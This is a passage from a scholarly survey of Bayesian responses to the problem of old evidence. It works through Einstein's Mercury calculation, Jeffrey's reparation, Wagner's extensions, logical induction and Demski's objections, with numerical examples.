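Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson dropped the requirement of entailment in 2015. In their version, X is the proposition that H adequately explains E, and Y is the proposition that H's best competitor adequately explains E. With E certain, they assumed four inequalities, which Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, set out as follows:

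1. P(H | X and not-Y) > P(H | not-X and not-Y)
2. P(H | X and not-Y) > P(H | not-X and Y)
3. P(H | X and Y) > P(H | not-X and Y)
4. P(H | X and Y) ≥ P(H | not-X and not-Y)

The first two mean that H is better off as the only one of the two that explains E than it would be if it did not explain E. The other two mean that if both explain E, H is better off than if only the competitor does, and no worse off than if neither does. These probabilities of H satisfy all four:

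| | Competitor explains E | Competitor does not explain E |
|---|---|---|
| H explains E | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| H does not explain E | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every number in the top row is at least as high as every number in the bottom row. P(H|X) is a weighted average of the top row, and P(H|not-X) is a weighted average of the bottom row. So if all four cases have nonzero probability, P(H|X) is higher than P(H|not-X), and learning X raises the probability of H. If the four cases are equally likely, the probability of H rises from 0.325 to 0.45.

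In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2017) accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but denies that it extends to explanations that only make the old evidence E probable. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer, and H is the hypothesis that the patient smokes. If they already know how often smokers and non-smokers get lung cancer, those figures determine how probable H is, and learning that smoking explains the cancer does not change that probability. If they have only just learned the figures, they have new evidence, so the problem of old evidence does not arise.

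Kinney also considers cases without any frequencies. He imagines that two materials are stored together only once, in a warehouse that catches fire, and that scientists later propose a theory on which a fire was likely. Hartmann and Fitelson's first inequality then requires that the theory be more likely to explain the fire if it is true than if it is false. Kinney sees no independent reason to think so when there have been no other events of this kind. He concludes that their solution is unsound in some cases and under-motivated in the rest. The charge of unsoundness depends on the claim that explanations add no support once the frequencies are known, which other philosophers dispute. Neither charge affects the case of Mercury, where Einstein's theory yields a definite figure.

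Sprenger's own solution returns to implication and uses the counterfactual probabilities of a scientist who understands the theories but reasons imperfectly and does not know all the observations. He assumes that learning what a false hypothesis implies would not change this scientist's confidence in E. For example, if Steven has cancelled his ski trip, his remark that he would have bought a jacket for it tells us nothing about whether he will buy one. Sprenger also has to assume that E is not too probable if H is true but does not imply it. Eva and Hartmann find no general reason to accept this second assumption, since one can be confident of E on unrelated grounds. They also think it is often unclear what the imagined scientist would believe, because well-informed experts disagree.

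Eva and Hartmann think the relevant question is whether H is the only available hypothesis that adequately explains E. If H is more probable when it is the only adequate explanation than when it is not, then becoming more confident that it is the only one raises the probability of H. For example, suppose H has probability 0.5 if it is the only explanation and 0.1 otherwise. Increasing one's confidence from 0.2 to 0.8 that it is the only explanation then raises the probability of H from 0.18 to 0.42. In 1915 an unseen planet and a ring of matter around the sun were rival explanations of Mercury's motion, but Eva and Hartmann think neither was a serious competitor. Their account explains why a theory gains little when its rivals explain E equally well. However, their one assumption is that being the only explanation supports H, which is as close to the conclusion as the assumption they criticise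 in Earman.

### The view that no logical learning is needed

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects this whole line of work. He had defended the counterfactual reply for decades but now thinks it inconsistent for anyone who treats probabilities as a person's actual degrees of belief, because someone who knows E must give it probability 1. He turns to objective Bayesianism, on which P(A|B) measures how plausible the information B makes A, regardless of what anyone knows. One can then leave E out of B, even if everyone knows E.

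Howson follows an argument that Roger Rosenkrantz published in 1983, the year of Garber's paper. Let C be the relevant background information without E. Bayes' theorem gives

odds of H given E and C = odds of H given C × P(E | H and C) / P(E | not-H and C).

The numerator, the probability of Mercury's observed advance given general relativity (H), is 1 because Einstein's figure of 43 seconds of arc lies within the observed range. Howson takes classical gravitational theory to be the only serious rival, and on that theory the advance was extremely improbable. If that probability is 0.001 and H starts at 0.1, the odds on H rise from 1:9 to about 111:1, a probability of 0.99. Howson gives no exact starting probability. He argues that with such strong evidence it need only be non-negligible, which the simplicity and unity of general relativity justify. He thinks it is still needed, because someone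 could join the exact result of 100 coin tosses to the claim that the moon is mostly green cheese, and the combination would make that result certain without deserving any belief.

He also finds it bizarre that H ⊢ E, which amounts to a truth of arithmetic, should confirm a theory of physics. Physicists have said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity, and he thinks a theory of confirmation should agree with them. Discovering the entailment may have raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could also do that without being evidence. This counts against Garber's statement that the discovery, and not the empirical evidence, confirms the hypothesis. It is less damaging to Garber's whole position, since he left E's lasting status as evidence to be explained by the counterfactual reply.

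Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, deny that there was ever a problem. They argue that Glymour considered only one hypothesis rather than several, and that P(E|H) means how likely E would be if H were true, not how certain we now are of E. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, the probability of a positive result is about 0.06. Doctors rightly still use that number after seeing a positive result, and conclude that the patient has the disease with probability 0.17. For Mercury, Mortera and Thompson cite a 1992 calculation by William Jefferys and James Berger that favours Einstein over Newton by about 30 to 1. With a starting probability of 0.1, this would raise the probability of general relativity to only about 0.77.

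The order of discovery can still matter. In Mortera and Thompson's main example, a murder suspect blames a Samoan man, and DNA from the scene is about 300 times more likely if it came from a Samoan. In their model, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 36% if he did not know about the DNA report when he said this, and above 90% if he did. The probabilities differ because he could have shaped his story to fit the report only if he knew about it.

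Unlike logical learning, this approach explains why Mercury's motion is still evidence for general relativity. It works best when the rival theories assign definite probabilities to the evidence. Howson's calculation also replaces "not-H" with the one serious rival, so it leaves out the possibility that both theories are wrong, which Glymour had found hard to assess.

Howson's formula does not explain the rise in Einstein's confidence in November 1915. On Howson's account, P(E | H and C) was 1 even before Einstein did the calculation, because his theory already entailed the result. Einstein found out what that probability was, and the formula does not represent that discovery. Howson says his own calculation shows how an ideal reasoner might respond to being told of the entailment, and that Einstein almost certainly did not reason this way. He accepts that on the usual probability axioms,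 learning a mathematical truth cannot confirm anything. But he thinks Bayesians urgently need an account of how evidence can make an unproved mathematical claim more or less probable. Einstein faced such a claim before he finished his calculation, when he did not yet know what his equations implied about Mercury.

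## Accounts that do not condition on the entailment, 1991 to 2026

Garber and Jeffrey had both represented Einstein's discovery as conditioning on H ⊢ E, but two later accounts represent it differently. In his second method, Jeffrey considers how the discovery would have changed a person's opinions if they had made it before they knew E. In "Logical Induction" (2016), five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley describe a reasoner that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical claims as it calculates.

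### Reparation

Jeffrey proposed his second method in a 1991 postscript to his 1983 paper. He expanded the postscript in *Probability reparation* (1995), after discussions with the philosopher Lyle Zynda. In *Testing Scientific Theories* (2004), he returned to old evidence, drawing on the physicist Christiaan Huygens, who wrote in 1690 that principles gain probability when their consequences match what people have already observed, and above all when they correctly predict something new.

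Once E is certain, the case in which H is true and E is false has probability 0, so discovering that H implies E rules out nothing. Before E was known, that case still had some probability to lose. Reparation therefore has three steps:

1. Take the opinions the person had before knowing E or the explanation.
2. Work out how the explanation would have changed them, and write each change as a factor, the new probability divided by the old.
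3. Multiply the person's present probabilities by the same factors, and rescale them so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the earlier probabilities were those in the first column of this table:

| | Before E was known | With the explanation | Factor | Now that E is known | With the factors applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| H without E | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
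| E without H | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learning E leaves only the first and third rows, so H has probability 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. If H implies E, H cannot be true without E, and here the explanation moves the 0.1 in the second row to the first, which doubles the first row and leaves the third unchanged. Applying the same factors to the present probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 gives 2/3 and 2/3, which rescale to 1/2 each. Someone who found the explanation before learning E would also end at 0.2/0.4, or 1/2, so the order of the two discoveries makes no difference.

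This resembles the "evolving probability" model that Garber had rejected. His main objection was that P(E|H) is already 1 for old evidence, which reparation avoids by making the change at a point where P(E|H) was still 0.5. But his complaint that such a model leaves the change in P(H) undetermined still applies. P(H) ends at 1/4 if the 0.1 goes to "E without H" instead, and stays at 1/3 if the 0.1 is spread over the other three rows in proportion to their size.

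H's gain in the example depends on the assumption that finding that H implies E, at a time when E was uncertain, would have left the probability of H at 0.2. This is close to the condition on S in Jeffrey's 1983 theorem, and one can doubt it for similar reasons. E had a probability of only 0.3, and a person might lower their probability for H on finding that it implies something unlikely. But if the probability of E given not-H stays the same, H still gains as long as the discovery would have left its probability above 1/9. For instance, if the discovery would have lowered it from 0.2 to 0.15, it now rises from 1/3 to about 0.41.

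### Wagner's extensions

In *Old Evidence and New Explanation*, the mathematician Carl Wagner (1997) removed two restrictions by letting E be highly probable rather than certain and letting H make E more probable without implying it. Suppose the person in the table has become 95% sure of E, by Jeffrey conditioning, and then finds that H would make E 90% probable. Before the person became 95% sure of E, this finding would have changed the first two rows from 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.18 and 0.02, multiplying them by 1.8 and 0.2. Applying the same factors to the person's present probabilities raises the probability of H from about 0.32 to about 0.46. With these factors, H gains whenever E is now more probable than its initial 0.3. If the person knew all along how probable H makes E, every factor is 1 and the probabilities stay the same, which agrees with Kinney's verdict on the smoker with lung cancer.

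Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, asks that any formula of this kind come with a condition under which it is right to use it. For Jeffrey conditioning, the condition is that certain conditional probabilities have not changed. For reparation, the condition concerns Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the number by which a discovery multiplies the odds between two propositions. In the table, the explanation moves the odds of "H and E" against "E without H" from 1:2 to 1:1, a factor of 2, whether or not the person knows E yet. The uniformity principle holds that the same discovery should always have the same Bayes factors.

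That is plausible for a derivation, since the steps from H to E are the same whoever reads them, but less plausible when knowing E affects how far one trusts the derivation. A calculation that gives the number its author hoped for deserves more suspicion than the same calculation done without knowing that number, and Einstein and Besso had already been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

In *Old Evidence and New Explanation III* (2001), Wagner extended the analysis to a hypothesis that bears on a list of pieces of evidence, possibly an infinite one. He showed that no account of Garber's type can reproduce the results of reparation in this general form. Reparation is therefore a different method from conditioning on H ⊢ E. But the result counts against Garber only if reparation gives the right answers, which depends on the uniformity principle.

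### Opinions that nobody held

Reparation uses information that a person's present opinions do not contain. Suppose a second person gave the four rows of the table probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 before learning E, and now also gives H a probability of 1/3. If the explanation moves the 0.3 up to the first row, this person's probability for H rises to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, whereas the first person's rose only to 1/2. Two people who now agree about H and E should therefore respond differently to the same derivation if their earlier opinions differed in this way.

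This makes Glymour's objections to counterfactual belief relevant again. Einstein was already hoping in 1907 to explain Mercury's anomaly, years before he had general relativity, so he never held an opinion about the theory while unsure of the anomaly. The "earlier" opinions therefore have to be imaginary, and Glymour and van Fraassen both doubted that such opinions have definite values.

Reparation gives H the same final probability as the counterfactual reply, provided the explanation would have changed neither the earlier P(H) nor the earlier probability of E given not-H. In the table, H began with odds of 1:4, and E had probability 0.25 if H was false. Howson's formula multiplies 1:4 by 1/0.25 to give 1:1, the same answer as reparation. The two accounts differ over the probability of E given H before Einstein's calculation. Howson takes it to have been 1 all along, so that the calculation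 changed nothing, while Jeffrey takes it to have been lower until someone did the calculation.

Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, argues that the task is to explain how an insight raised a scientist's confidence while the scientist knew E, and that imagining the scientist did not know E does not explain this. This objection to Sprenger applies less to reparation, because reparation's last step acts on the opinions of someone who does know E. But the size of that step still comes from imagined opinions, so reparation explains Einstein's excitement only if some judgment of this sort guided him. A rough judgment would be enough, such as that a false theory would have been very unlikely to give 43 seconds.

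### How logical induction works

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) began with an example from mathematics. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, they felt tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They could not use probability theory to work out how much more confident to become, because it assumes logical omniscience. Howson wanted Bayesians to fill this gap.

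Their model has four parts:

- **A list of theorems.** Each day a mechanical process adds proved sentences to a list. On day n it might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- **Prices.** Each day the reasoner writes down a price between 0 and 1 for each of finitely many sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 0.75.
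- **Traders.** A trader is a program that writes a strategy each day for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. It has to be efficient, which means that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. One simple trader compares the prices of A and not-not-A, buys the cheaper and sells the dearer.
- **A test for exploitation.** On each day, consider every way of making the sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings can grow without limit in some of these cases over time, while its losses stay within a fixed limit in all of them.

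A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. This weakens the old coherence requirement that no set of bets can guarantee a loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. Each day the algorithm adds traders to a pool, caps each trader's losses, and weights the traders so that the pool's total possible loss is finite. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the amount each trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices. If the pool would buy a share at 30 cents and sell it at 70, for example, then at some price in between it does neither.

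Suppose the sentence is that Einstein's equations, worked through in a certain way, give 43 seconds per century. Until a proof reaches the list, the sentence is false in some of the remaining cases, and a trader who buys it at 60 cents could lose the money, so its price can stay well below 1. Once the sentence is on the list, it is true in every remaining case. If its price then stayed below 90 cents, a trader who bought one share a day would gain at least ten cents a day at no risk. The price must therefore approach 1. It may also come close to 1 before the proof reaches the list, if traders have noticed a pattern in similar calculations.

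A logical inductor also avoids Eells's objection to Garber's model, because it need not recognise every tautology. It can assign one too low a probability until a trader profits from the error.

### Change without conditioning

The algorithm computes each day's prices afresh against a larger pool of traders, rather than conditioning the previous day's prices on newly proved theorems. A price can therefore move on a day when nothing relevant has been proved, because a new trader exploits a pattern in the prices. Early prices may also be incoherent. If "A and B" costs 30 cents and B costs 20, the ratio that should give the probability of A given B is 1.5.

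Jeffrey had allowed for changes like this in 1983, with his example of the listener to the Shakespeare recording. Abram Demski, who has worked on logical uncertainty, made the connection in a 2020 essay, *Radical Probabilism*, named after Jeffrey's term for his own view. He treats logical induction as showing how opinions can change without conditioning and still be constrained, since a careless pattern of changes would let some trader profit.

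Demski had also found a reason to distrust conditioning on proofs. Suppose a reasoner gives A probability 1/2. Someone picks a theorem B that the reasoner has not recognised as a theorem and thinks only 50% likely if A is true. Because B is a theorem, "if A then B" is also provable. Conditioning on that sentence eliminates the cases where A is true and B is false, which make up half of A's probability, so A drops to 1/3. A second theorem of the same kind lowers it to 1/5, and a third to 1/9. Proofs of "if not-A then B" raise it again. All the sentences proved are true, and the theorems need not be related to A. Demski called such a reasoner trollable, and showed that the problem remains if it conditions on a sentence being provable instead of on the sentence itself.

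This is a worry for Garber's model once it has to cover more than one problem. Conditioning can still work, because the mathematician Sam Eisenstat later found a method that resists trolling. His reasoner conditions on the fact that a random process announced a theorem, which is more informative than the theorem alone.

Logical inductors resist it without any such device. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and climbing back above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining more than 20 cents per cycle forever. The trader must stick to one share, because buying ten, then a hundred, then a thousand would risk ever larger losses.

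### The authors' verdict on old evidence

Garrabrant and colleagues listed the use of old evidence among seventeen things that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They proved that logical inductors satisfy the first twelve, and called the case of old evidence "interesting but unclear". They thought logical inductors solve the problem in a weak sense, because the inductors get better over time at finding patterns in data they have already seen. But they required a strong solution to explain how to produce new scientific theories, and a logical inductor approaches that task "by sheer brute force", running through every efficient method of detecting patterns.

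That is a stricter demand than Glymour's. He asked how a known fact can support a theory that someone has already thought of, not how to think of theories. Logical induction also answers his narrower question less fully than the paper's wording might suggest, for a different reason. The Mercury case combines a mathematical claim with an empirical one. "Logical Induction" says that some sentences could represent observations, such as the bits of a camera image, but leaves this for later work. No list of theorems will ever settle whether general relativity is true, so the price of H must end up strictly between 0 and 1. It must also cohere with the other prices, but it can still rise or fall when H ⊢ E is proved. Garber's theorem had also left both outcomes possible.

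Eells and Hacking had both asked for a betting requirement that is weaker than coherence and does not demand logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues based their theory on one. They also credit Eells with discussing the requirement that the method be computable, which theirs is, and with naming several other requirements that it meets. Their limit on traders' running time also provides a version of the complexity measure that Eells lacked.

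The guarantees hold only in the long run, though. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function gives the time a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion even if its prices on any finite number of days were replaced with nonsense. The criterion therefore implies nothing about what anyone ought to have believed on 18 November 1915. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way the algorithm updates is "not very transparent", and that a more principled account of the individual steps may be possible.

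### Evidence that was never new

Both accounts leave out a case that Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* takes from the researcher Paul Christiano. Two reasoners want to know whether every number has some property. The weaker one cannot work out individual cases in advance, so it checks a few small numbers and gains confidence each time. The stronger one can deduce the small cases immediately and gave them probability 1 from the start, so checking them cannot raise its confidence. It has to do the extra work of checking harder cases to learn what the weaker one learned from easy ones.

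Suppose the weaker reasoner gives the generalisation probability 1/2 and thinks that, if it is false, each small case has a 1/2 chance of holding. Conditioning on five successes raises the generalisation's probability to 32/33, or about 0.97. The stronger reasoner could have started at 0.97, but then something other than conditioning must have produced that value. Reparation does not help, because the stronger reasoner has no earlier opinions to go back to.

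Bayesians usually handle old evidence by pretending that every hypothesis was present from the beginning and scoring them all on all the evidence. Demski objects that this rewards theories that have the data copied into them, such as a "theory of gravity" that merely lists every observed orbit. In physics, a preference for simple hypotheses removes the reward, because each bit of data copied into a theory halves its prior probability, and predicting that bit correctly at most doubles it again. In mathematics, the penalty is too small to prevent this kind of cheating. Someone who claims a deep insight into the primes can hide an ordinary prime-finding program inside the theory, which adds only a few lines and predicts every prime.

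Demski thinks the pretence also leaves the main question unanswered. People can consider only a few hypotheses at a time, and they think of new ones and drop old ones. He asks whether there are principles of rationality for doing this, including for how much credit a new hypothesis should get for facts known before anyone thought of it.
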